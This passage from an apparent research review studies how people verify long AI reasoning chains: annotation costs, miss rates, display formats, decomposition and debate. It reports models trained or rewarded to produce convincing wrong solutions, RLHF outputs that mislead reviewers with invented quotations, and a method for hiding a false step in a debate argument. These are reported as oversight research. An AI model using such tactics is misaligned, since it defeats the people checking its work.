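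The researchers grouped steps into sections instead of having people mark every step, because splitting the text at blank lines produced a great many steps, often too small to contribute anything on their own. GPT-4 did the grouping, with each section covering one subtask such as analysing the problem or verifying a calculation, and wrote a brief summary of each section. The researchers then split any section of more than 50 steps. The average chain had 16 sections.

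Annotators with graduate degrees in the relevant subjects first checked the question and the final answer. For every section, they then recorded whether it tried a new approach, whether it helped, whether it contained an error and whether the model re-examined its own work in it. If a section was wrong, they also gave the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction.

Grouping steps this way reduces the number of verdicts, and the summaries help the reader keep track of the argument. But an annotator who wants to rule out an error in a section still has to read every step in it, so part of the work remains proportional to length.

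DeltaBench reports an average cost of about $15 per chain, or roughly $18,500 in total, but doesn't report the hours worked. Three people annotated each chain, two more reviewed it, and another five did spot checks across the collection. If the $15 covers everyone and the average wage was $20 an hour, each chain took 45 minutes of combined work, or less than three minutes per section, compared with 16 minutes per step for Hard2Verify. A higher wage would mean even less time per section. The comparison is rough because the wage is a guess, but DeltaBench's annotators can hardly have examined each section as closely as Hard2Verify's experts examined each step.

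DeltaBench doesn't show how much effort it takes to accept a long chain as correct. The researchers used automatic checks to select chains that probably contained errors, so the annotators seldom had to confirm that thousands of tokens contained none. The researchers also don't break the effort down by length.

In one comparison, AI verifiers that read the whole chain at once scored markedly worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Models that scored one section at a time varied less with length but did worse overall. All the models dated from early 2025 or earlier, and people's accuracy may not decline in the same way.

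### Measured time at different lengths

The best figures on how much time people spend on long chains come from records of AI agents. These records are an imperfect stand-in for proofs because they contain actions and tool outputs as well as reasoning, and because the annotators usually look for the cause of a failure. But researchers have reported times for records of very different lengths.

| Source | Material | Average length | Time for one reader |
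|---|---|---|---|
| *MAADBench* | Who&When, failed agent runs | 22 steps | 27.5 minutes |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench* | Failed agent runs | 156 steps | 30–40 minutes |
| Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL* | Web research runs | 287,000 tokens | 30 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Software repair runs | 617,000 tokens | 40 minutes |

From the first row to the second, the number of steps grows sevenfold, but checking time grows by less than 50%. If checking time were proportional to length, the longer runs would have taken more than three hours each to check. In TRAIL, the software runs are about twice as long as the web research runs and took a third more time to check.

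The available timings don't show that long chains are quick to check. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators AI-written summaries to help them navigate, and warn that different collections count steps differently. TRAIL's two sets differ in both tasks and agents. Its times are round numbers and exclude four further rounds of checking at 20 minutes each. *MAADBench* adds those rounds and arrives at almost two hours per run.

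TRAIL's annotators got through roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tokens a minute. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked people's reading while they compared answers, recorded speeds of about 180 to 190 words a minute, or around 250 tokens. Nobody can read a whole agent run forty times faster than that, so TRAIL's annotators must have skipped most of the text, much of which is repeated or machine-generated. Even with ordinary answers, the people in the tracking study covered less than 60% of the words.

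Skipping makes sense for someone who already knows that the run failed. *CodeTracer* (2026) describes a systematic way to do it. The annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the bad output, asks which earlier decision led to that step, and continues backwards until the trail ends. The work depends on the length of this trail rather than the whole run. But the method needs a visible failure to start from, which a reviewer deciding whether to accept a proof doesn't have.

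The verdicts reached in these short times were also not very reliable. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators examined the same run, they named the same step as the root of the failure in only 40% of cases, and in 38% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The 30 to 40 minutes don't include the time two experts then spent settling the disagreements, or the final review of every run. People probably spent about half an hour on a run whatever its length and accepted a less reliable verdict on the long ones. The model with fixed assurance describes a different situation, and nobody has tested it.

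In larger datasets, even a single human reading of every run becomes hard to manage. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps. At the 74 seconds per step implied by the Who&When figures, one person would need about 1,300 hours to read them once. The researchers considered purely manual annotation prohibitively expensive and had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels, which two people then checked against the complete runs. The two checkers agreed closely, but both had started from the same draft.

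### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given the same reviewers chains of different lengths, with known errors, and recorded both their time and the errors they missed. Controlled studies use chains that are too short to distinguish between the models of checking time. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 people on problems whose solutions averaged fewer than four steps. Even with four steps and a 2% error rate, the first-error formula predicts 3.9 steps of reading instead of 4, and there are only six pairs of steps to compare.

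Studies of how long people take to solve problems offer only indirect evidence about checking time, because checking someone else's solution is a different task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites an experiment in which problems that drew longer reasoning from AI models also took people longer, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.89 across seven kinds of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between the length of a question and the time people took to answer it. If longer chains tend to come from harder problems, their individual steps may also take longer to check, and even a budget based on the simple proportional model would then be too low.

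Existing data could fill part of this gap without new labelling. Comparing PRM800K's recorded times with where its labellers stopped, across tens of thousands of solutions, would show whether checking time rises in proportion to the number of steps read, at least for easy steps and chains of a few dozen steps. It would not show how many errors the labellers missed, and measuring checking time for chains of hundreds of steps would require a new experiment.

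## How often reviewers miss errors, and how presentation changes it

The calculations for repeated readings assumed that each reader misses a quarter of the errors. In controlled studies with short material, the share of wrong answers that people missed ranged from less than a fifth to 70%. The rate depends on how the solution looks on screen, how much time the reviewer has and how developers trained the model that wrote it.

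### Plain text against an interactive display

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of presentation most directly, in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They randomly assigned 125 American undergraduates to one of four displays and had each student judge ten solutions to grade-school word problems. One problem was to find the floor area, in square feet, of a bathroom with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The solutions had four to seven steps. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students decided, with no time limit, whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

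One group read plain text. The other three displays put the problem and a short summary of its numbers on the left and the reasoning on the right, and each quantity kept its colour throughout. The reasoning appeared as text that students stepped through, as lines of simple code, or as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose links are calculations.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
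|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays beat plain text by a statistically significant margin, both on verdicts and on locating the error. Their verdict scores did not differ significantly from one another, so the features they share (the layout, the summary and the colours) may matter more than the graph. No two displays differed significantly in time. Students with the graph caught more errors than those with plain text in about the same time, but the study doesn't establish that they worked faster. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, locations and times, which is probably a copying error, though the comparisons between pairs of displays have their own figures.

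Each student judged nine flawed solutions and one sound one, so the share of correct verdicts gives only a range for the miss rate. With plain text, students gave an average of 7.35 correct verdicts out of ten. If they all accepted the sound solution, they caught 6.35 of the nine errors and missed 29%. If they all rejected it, they caught 7.35 and missed 18%. The miss rate is between these two figures, and the same calculation gives a range of 5% to 16% for the graph. If both groups treated the sound solution alike, the graph cut misses by about half or more. That is at least close to the effect of the slower, more careful reading considered earlier, without the extra time.

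Because nine of the ten solutions were flawed, a student who rejected everything unread would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. An even mix covering all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions, and they worried that students would tire. They also left out problems with more than seven steps to avoid overburdening participants. The study therefore can't show whether people miss a larger share of errors in longer chains, or whether a graph still helps when it has a hundred nodes. Its students spent about 12 seconds on each step, while Hard2Verify's first readers spent ten minutes.

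Someone also has to convert each solution into the display, and in the experiment a language model did this. The errors in those solutions were already labeled, so they were sure to remain after the conversion. With an ordinary solution, the model might fix or drop a faulty step without flagging it, and the reviewer would then be checking a different argument.

### What long raw working does to a reader

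For longer chains, the evidence is mostly people's own reports of what they found difficult. In the survey that preceded their error-finding tool, Chen and colleagues showed the nine users a flawed chain and asked how they checked it. Several found it too long and repetitive, and wanted a summary. One remarked that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier". Some began by asking whether the initial plan made sense, others went to the key assumptions and results, and one looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself.

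Self-corrections especially troubled the users who couldn't connect premises to conclusions. A reader who finds a wrong number in step 20 must check whether the model withdrew it later, perhaps in step 45, and whether any step in between still relies on it. A finished write-up mostly avoids this problem because it leaves out the withdrawn step.

The tool, ReasonDiag, splits a chain into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim. It looks up factual claims on the web. For inferences, a language model translates the premises and conclusion into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. The user sees the chain as a row of dots, with suspected errors in red and arcs leading to the later steps that depend on them. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries.

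Chen and colleagues tested the automatic part on 13 chains containing 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it flagged 80% of the faulty sentences in a chain, but only 31% of its flags were right. Asking GPT-5 for a yes or no on every sentence caught 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of those flags were right. Chen and colleagues prefer the tool, which misses fewer errors but raises more false flags, because checking a false flag takes one extra look, while a missed error can mean searching the whole chain again. That argument depends on the list of flags staying short. In the longest chain, with 154 checkable sentences, only one flag in twenty was right. A single misjudged step near the beginning can lead the tool to flag everything that depends on it, and such knock-on flags made up 44% of the false ones.

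Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two chains and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study didn't measure how many errors they found, and no comparison group read the same chains in plain text, so the ratings show that people liked the tool but not that it made them more accurate.

The sessions do show how such a tool can help. A mathematics student started at the wrong final answer of a 97-step chain and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. The second chain was about a baseball player's statistics from 1977. The model first gave figures with remarks such as "but I'm not sure", then restated them as facts in later steps without new evidence. Someone who reads only the end of such a chain won't see the earlier doubt, and a summary can leave it out too. Chen and colleagues report that in March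 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only summaries of the models' reasoning.

One participant said that even after the tool had pointed to an error, finding its cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Another complained that with many crossing lines it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which". The second complaint is a reason to doubt that the advantage of graphs on six-step problems would carry over to long chains unless most of the links were hidden.

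### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Developers can also change the text itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied legibility, or how easily a reader can tell whether a piece of reasoning is correct. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school problems, rewarding it only for right answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of working each problem, and eventually became almost unreadable.

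Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper. As the model's training went on, they became slower and less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues show human accuracy only in graphs, but OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the contractors made "nearly twice as many errors" on the highly optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

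The remedy was a training game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two parts:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.

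The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's training material for the next round, so a trick that worked once soon stops working. Ideally, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one, whichever prover wrote it (soundness). Real models only approximate this. The small verifier stands in for a hurried human. Kirchner and colleagues got good results when it was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions again became hard to read.

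In the main human test, 75 contractors gave 15,983 verdicts. As the helpful prover was trained, they judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct.

The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution sets this up correctly but claims that 5 × 9 is 36, which a reviewer will catch by checking the arithmetic. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, then makes no calculation mistakes in concluding that the father is 75, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

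The human evidence on sneaky solutions is weak, though. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution. They saw the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their scores. Kirchner and colleagues themselves call the pilot potentially flawed.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover, whose solutions people could check, solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

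Whether the more legible solutions are worth the lower accuracy depends partly on reviewers' time. On average, a reviewer must read 1.67 solutions from the 60% model for each one accepted, compared with 1.25 from the 80% model. The legible solutions therefore save time only if each takes over a quarter less time to check. Even if they don't save time, they may be the better choice if reviewers miss fewer errors in them.

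Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell because the model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee split these tasks between two models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's working in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%.

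The separation clearly preserved accuracy, but the gap of almost 35 points probably exaggerates its advantage. In the ordinary game, the prover couldn't reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the lost accuracy. They also didn't run a test with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, which is encouraging but doesn't show that reviewers would catch more errors in them.

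A translator that always keeps the solver's answer also has to write up the wrong ones, which were 43% of the total here, and could make a false conclusion look well argued. Kim and Lee designed their reward to prevent this. Among translations that the verifier rates above average, more convincing ones get a lower reward if the solver was wrong. It is still unclear whether this is enough to protect a human reader. The translation also doesn't have to follow the solver's own reasoning, so it is more useful for checking whether a conclusion is right than for learning how the model reached it.

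### Wrong answers that look right

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If an answer hides an error and the raters miss it, the answer scores as well as a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch.

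In the reading task, 35 people with experience in teaching, writing or similar work had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs from the model before and after RLHF.

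| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's actual performance barely improved, and the reviewers' effort did not drop. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

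Reviewers had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. At the roughly 250 tokens a minute recorded in the tracking study, a reviewer could read about 15% of a passage in that time. Reviewers had to search for relevant parts and otherwise rely on the model's argument. Before RLHF, that argument often had visible flaws, such as defending one answer and then switching to the other. After RLHF, it was more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics or with passages taken out of context. One reviewer agreed with a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

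The programs changed similarly, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers stopped trying to follow them and relied on tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while some from the trained model passed every test the reviewer wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but reviewers found it easier to reject.

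A follow-up casts doubt on how typical this training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the passages so short during training that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. They estimate that the missing text was essential in 86–88% of cases. The model that assigned the rewards didn't see the passage, so it could reward little except plausibility.

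Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full passages and a newer model, and the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and shortened passages, the share stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentions this choice.

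The criticism matters more for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models than for the study's findings about reviewers, since Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part. Whatever produced the outputs, motivated people who used all their time accepted up to 70% of the wrong ones. A reviewer with too little time to consult the source can't make up for it by reading the argument more carefully.

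### Spotting reviewers who have stopped reading

Reviewers also get tired, so Zhou and colleagues kept their sessions to 20–30 minutes. Kirchner and colleagues limited each person to four hours in total. Neither team reports how accuracy changed during a session, and checking a long chain can take far longer than either limit.

An organiser can plant errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, much as PRM800K's organisers used pre-marked solutions. If misses are independent, a reviewer who misses 25% of errors will miss three planted errors in a row only 1.6% of the time, while one who accepts everything unread will always miss all three. Three misses in a row are therefore a good reason to check that reviewer's other work.

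Measuring a careful reviewer's miss rate takes many more planted errors than catching a reviewer who isn't reading. If a reviewer misses 5 of 20 planted errors, the estimated miss rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Cutting the margin to five points takes nearly 290 planted errors. With one error per solution, at Hard2Verify's 90 minutes per solution, that would take over 430 hours of marking. For hard material, planted errors can still expose a reviewer who isn't reading, but an organiser can realistically get a precise miss rate only for a group of reviewers, by pooling their results.

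The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. If they are all arithmetic slips, a reviewer can pass the test by checking sums and still overlook a step that multiplies the wrong quantity. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using sneaky solutions to train AI critics, and the same solutions could also be used to test people. The test must include correct solutions too, or a reviewer who rejects everything would score well. Kirchner and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and dropped four contractors whose verdicts were no better than chance.

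It also helps to ask reviewers where the error is, because someone who guesses that a six-step solution is wrong has a one-in-six chance of naming the right step. Zhou and colleagues' plain-text group scored seven points lower on locating errors than on judging whether a solution was correct.

Planting errors in a real chain saves time, because the reviewer has to read that chain anyway. But if reviewers are told to stop at the first error they find, the organiser has to restore the original step after they find a planted one and ask them to continue. Someone also has to record every change so that no planted error ends up in the accepted version.

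Marking times are easy to collect. Zhou and colleagues excluded four students who averaged less than 20 seconds or more than 400 seconds per solution, suspecting that they had guessed or got distracted. For longer texts, reading speed sets a minimum marking time. At 185 words a minute, a 3,000-word proof takes 16 minutes just to read once, so a reviewer who accepts it after five minutes can't have read it all. A rejection after five minutes may be sound, because the reviewer may have found a fatal error on the first page. The organiser should therefore look for fast acceptances rather than all fast verdicts.

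A long marking time doesn't show that the reviewer checked carefully. The reviewer may have left the page open, and Wen and colleagues' reviewers used their full three minutes and still accepted most of the model's wrong answers after RLHF. A display that shows one step at a time can record which steps the reviewer opened, which at least shows whether they reached the end. To detect fatigue, the organiser can spread planted errors evenly over the session and compare how many the reviewer catches in the first and last hours.

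## Whether checking single steps amounts to checking the whole

A chain that would take one reviewer several days could be split among ten people, each judging a few steps without reading the rest. There is a simple argument that this is enough for a proof. Suppose every step follows from the problem's assumptions and earlier steps, and the last step is the claim to be proved. If the assumptions are true, the first step is true. The next step relies only on what has already been shown to be true, so it is true too, and so on to the last step. No reviewer has to understand the whole proof, but every step has to pass, because a single wrong one can leave the conclusion unproved.

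Splitting the steps among several reviewers gets the chain checked sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total work. If ten people check ten steps each, a 100-step chain still takes the 17 reviewer-hours estimated earlier. The total may rise, because all ten have to learn the definitions.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that lets a reviewer check a proof one part at a time. The proof is divided into modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion in ordinary language. The reviewer takes the results that a module cites as given and judges only whether the module's own argument works. If the modules are short and cite few others, the amount of text needed for one check doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

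Decomposition, as researchers call this splitting, works under five conditions:

- The text contains every step that the argument needs.
- Each step names the earlier results it relies on, so that nobody has to search for them (a search that gets slower as the chain gets longer).
- Terms keep their meaning, and an assumption made for one part of the proof stays in that part.
- The references never run in a circle.
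- The last step is the claim that someone actually asked about.

Most of these conditions concern how the steps fit together, so a reviewer who sees one step can't confirm them.

### A false proof that passes line by line

This argument concludes that a square's area in square metres is never smaller than its side in metres:

1. In this proof, a "number" is a whole number greater than zero.
2. Every number is at least 1.
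3. By line 2, x ≥ 1 for every number x. Multiplying both sides by x gives x² ≥ x.
4. The side of a square, measured in metres, is a number.
5. By lines 3 and 4, the area of a square in square metres is at least its side in metres.

The conclusion is false, because a square with a side of half a metre has an area of a quarter of a square metre. But five reviewers who each saw only one line and the lines it cites could pass all five. Line 1 is a definition, and lines 2 and 3 are right for whole numbers. Line 4 cites nothing, so its reviewer would see no other line, and in everyday language a length in metres is a number. Line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 as worded. The error is that "number" means a whole number in line 3 and any positive quantity in line 4.

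Anyone who reads all five lines has a good chance of noticing the shift in meaning. The reviewer of line 4 would notice it too if the definition were included, because they would then read that every square's side is a whole number of metres. Whoever hands out the steps can therefore make such shifts detectable within a single step by writing out each definition in full, but this takes preparation time and requires recognising which words have a special meaning.

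A missing case can produce the same false result. Suppose a supposed proof that x² ≥ x for all real numbers covers only the cases where x is at least 1 and where x is 0 or less. Both cases are correct, but the inequality fails between 0 and 1, and no line covers those numbers. The reviewer of the last line can reject it if it has to state that the two cases cover every real number, but may never ask whether there is a third case if the line reads "the inequality holds in both cases".

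### Faults in the joints

Sometimes a later step uses an earlier result in a slightly stronger form than was proved. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an AI solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reviewer can see the error by comparing the lemma with the exact wording of the earlier result, without reading anything else, but could easily miss it when relying on memory or a paraphrase.

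Checking each step separately can miss circular reasoning. If lemma A cites lemma B and lemma B cites lemma A, both deductions may be valid, but neither lemma has been proved. A short program can find every such circle from a list of which steps cite which, without mathematical judgement. If the proof uses phrases like "as shown above" instead of naming steps, a person has to reconstruct that list first.

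Misapplied theorems are harder to catch because the theorem itself is true. For example, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval always reaches a maximum. The function 1/x is continuous for 0 < x ≤ 1 but has no maximum there, because the interval leaves out its endpoint at 0. To reject a step that claims 1/x has a maximum on this interval, a reviewer needs the theorem's exact conditions and the definition of the interval, which may be twenty pages earlier. One person can do this check, but not from the step alone.

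A flawless proof can also prove the wrong theorem, for instance by assuming something not given in the problem. In their tests on research problems, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a separate first check of whether the proof's theorem matches the problem as set. This check requires comparing the two statements, but a reviewer given a single step from the middle of the proof would have no reason to do that and may not even have the problem.

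### AI verifiers that work in pieces

Barkallah and colleagues had a language model rewrite proofs in their modular format and then judge each module separately. They tested this on 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. Human referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. A single run of the modular method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for a model that judged each original proof as a whole, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of the flags were right with either method. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

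The team also tested the method with parts left out, on the olympiad solutions from Hard2Verify. Judging each original step separately did worse than the full method, whether the model saw the step alone or alongside the whole solution. When the model rewrote the proof in modules but judged it all at once, it still did better than with the original text. So at least some of the benefit comes from spelling out premises and conclusions, rather than from dividing up the checking. The model may change the argument while rewriting it, so the team included an optional comparison with the original.

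Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a stricter approach on 21 AI proofs from First Proof, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The machine learning conference ICML lists the study as *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*. Sun's AI agent tries to write out each step in more detail, following the original reasoning, instead of judging whether the step looks right. It sorts what the step needs into statements from the proof itself, outside results, and trivial background facts. Each outside result needs a proof or a precise source, and the agent has to confirm that the result applies.

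Every step begins as "open". It becomes "verified" when the detailed version is complete, or "flawed" when the agent can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. The agent then rechecks the flaw in case it is a quibble. It accepts a proof only when every step is verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes five further attempts without progress.

To find out what the extra structure adds, Sun also had the same base model read the proofs sentence by sentence with similar instructions but without the rules about sources and dependencies. The table gives averages over three trials.

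| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Reading sentence by sentence accounts for the whole improvement in correct verdicts, so the totals don't support Sun's claim that the constraints are indispensable. Adding the constraints caught one more invalid proof but also rejected one more valid one. That is worthwhile for someone who mainly fears accepting a false proof, though the evidence comes from very few proofs.

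The agent's three wrong rejections came from conventions that the proofs left unstated. In one case, specialists assume that a certain kind of group is linear (its elements can be written as matrices), but the general definition allows groups that aren't. The agent did not add this assumption, so it rejected the proof. After Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, the agent accepted the proof. A human reviewer from outside the field could get stuck at the same point and would need a specialist to explain the convention.

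The models may also have seen the answers. First Proof's problems and discussions are public, so Sun threw out runs whose logs showed exposure to them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that its training had included this material. A well-worded request might instead work as well as the elaborate procedure, and the study can't establish which explanation is right. It also didn't include human reviewers or measure anyone's time, so it doesn't show that people would catch more errors by writing steps out, though that is plausible.

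### People who see only one piece

Outside mathematics, a claim rarely follows strictly from the evidence for it, so splitting an argument becomes riskier. Factored cognition is the idea that people can still handle complex intellectual work by dividing it into small, self-contained tasks. Ought, whose case for process supervision came up earlier, ran several experiments on it.

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an early experiment that tested problem-solving rather than checking. In 2018, 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone new. They started 40 puzzles and spent 48 hours in total, but solved four. Many of the relay chains were short, and Goldhaber and Evans caution that the programmers might have improved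 with practice.

The longest relay had 41 players, and a one-line bug remained at the end even though every player could see all the code. One participant commented that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and reading alone could take up a player's ten minutes. Together the players spent nearly seven hours without fixing a bug that one person might have fixed in an uninterrupted hour.

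Ought (2020) then tested checking directly, using arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review. Each judged one step at a time, such as whether the quotations made a subclaim likely or whether the subclaims together made the main claim likely, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

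When the judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. When they saw the argument in pieces, they could tell some true claims from false ones. At the best setting for combining their judgements, which Ought chose after seeing the results, they accepted one of the 25 false claims but only 10 of the 24 true ones. At another plausible setting, they accepted nine of the false claims and 12 of the true ones. People who saw the same step often disagreed widely, so the outcome depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

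In eight of those nine wrongly accepted arguments, the judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could see the problem but was allowed to answer only with quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

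Other evidence misleads only when taken out of context. In one argument, the words "rich kids" and "slumming brats" were quoted from a review as evidence that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review, and no short passage contained enough of them to make that clear.

Because every step must pass, false alarms also add up. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If judges at the best setting had rejected sound steps independently, a false-alarm rate of about 19% per step would be enough to explain the 14 true claims they rejected, though some of those rejections had other causes, such as ambiguous claims. At a 19% rate, fewer than 2% of sound 20-step arguments would pass. Ought proposed larger trees with simpler steps, which would help only if the simpler steps cut false alarms by more than the extra steps add.

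The method also took a lot of human effort. Ought collected about 32 judgements per argument, on reviews of perhaps 5,000 characters that one person can read in about five minutes. The hope was always to use it on material that nobody could read in full, but for that purpose the experiment is more a warning about missing evidence than a workable procedure.

### When nobody can find the error

A person might be able to check a long argument by reading only the parts in dispute. In AI debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges. One system breaks its argument into subclaims, the other picks the one it considers wrong, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. If the honest side can always find the false subclaim, the judge needs to check only a tiny part of the argument.

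Checking single steps often doesn't amount to checking the whole. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A small piece of logic shows how such an argument works. To defend a false claim F, pick any statement A that nobody can easily settle, and assert two things:

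- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

A dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by asserting an unsettled statement A and asserting that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false. An opponent who is certain that F is false still can't tell which assertion to attack without settling A. The debater can then replace each assertion X with two more by picking a new unsettled statement B and asserting that B implies X, and that if B implies X, then X is true. (In logic, "B implies X" is false only when B is true and X is false.) If X is true, both new assertions are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Repeating this gives four assertions, then eight, with only one false each time. After ten rounds, counting the first, there are 1,024 assertions,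 and a reviewer who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

Finding no error in a sample of steps is therefore weak evidence that such an argument is correct. An argument can be wrong while nearly all its steps are right, and training can make a model more likely to produce arguments like this. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for writing wrong solutions that were convincing, GPT-4 rated a growing share of the steps as correct.

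Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile, so these traits did not set them apart from dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments for comparison. Each had around 30 parts with less than half of it written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. A debater could object that an argument is suspiciously convoluted, but that objection may rest on an expert's intuition, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

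If an argument is short enough to write out in full, someone can check the whole argument by checking every step. Spot checks can also work on a longer argument if it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion.

### A reply, and what it assumes

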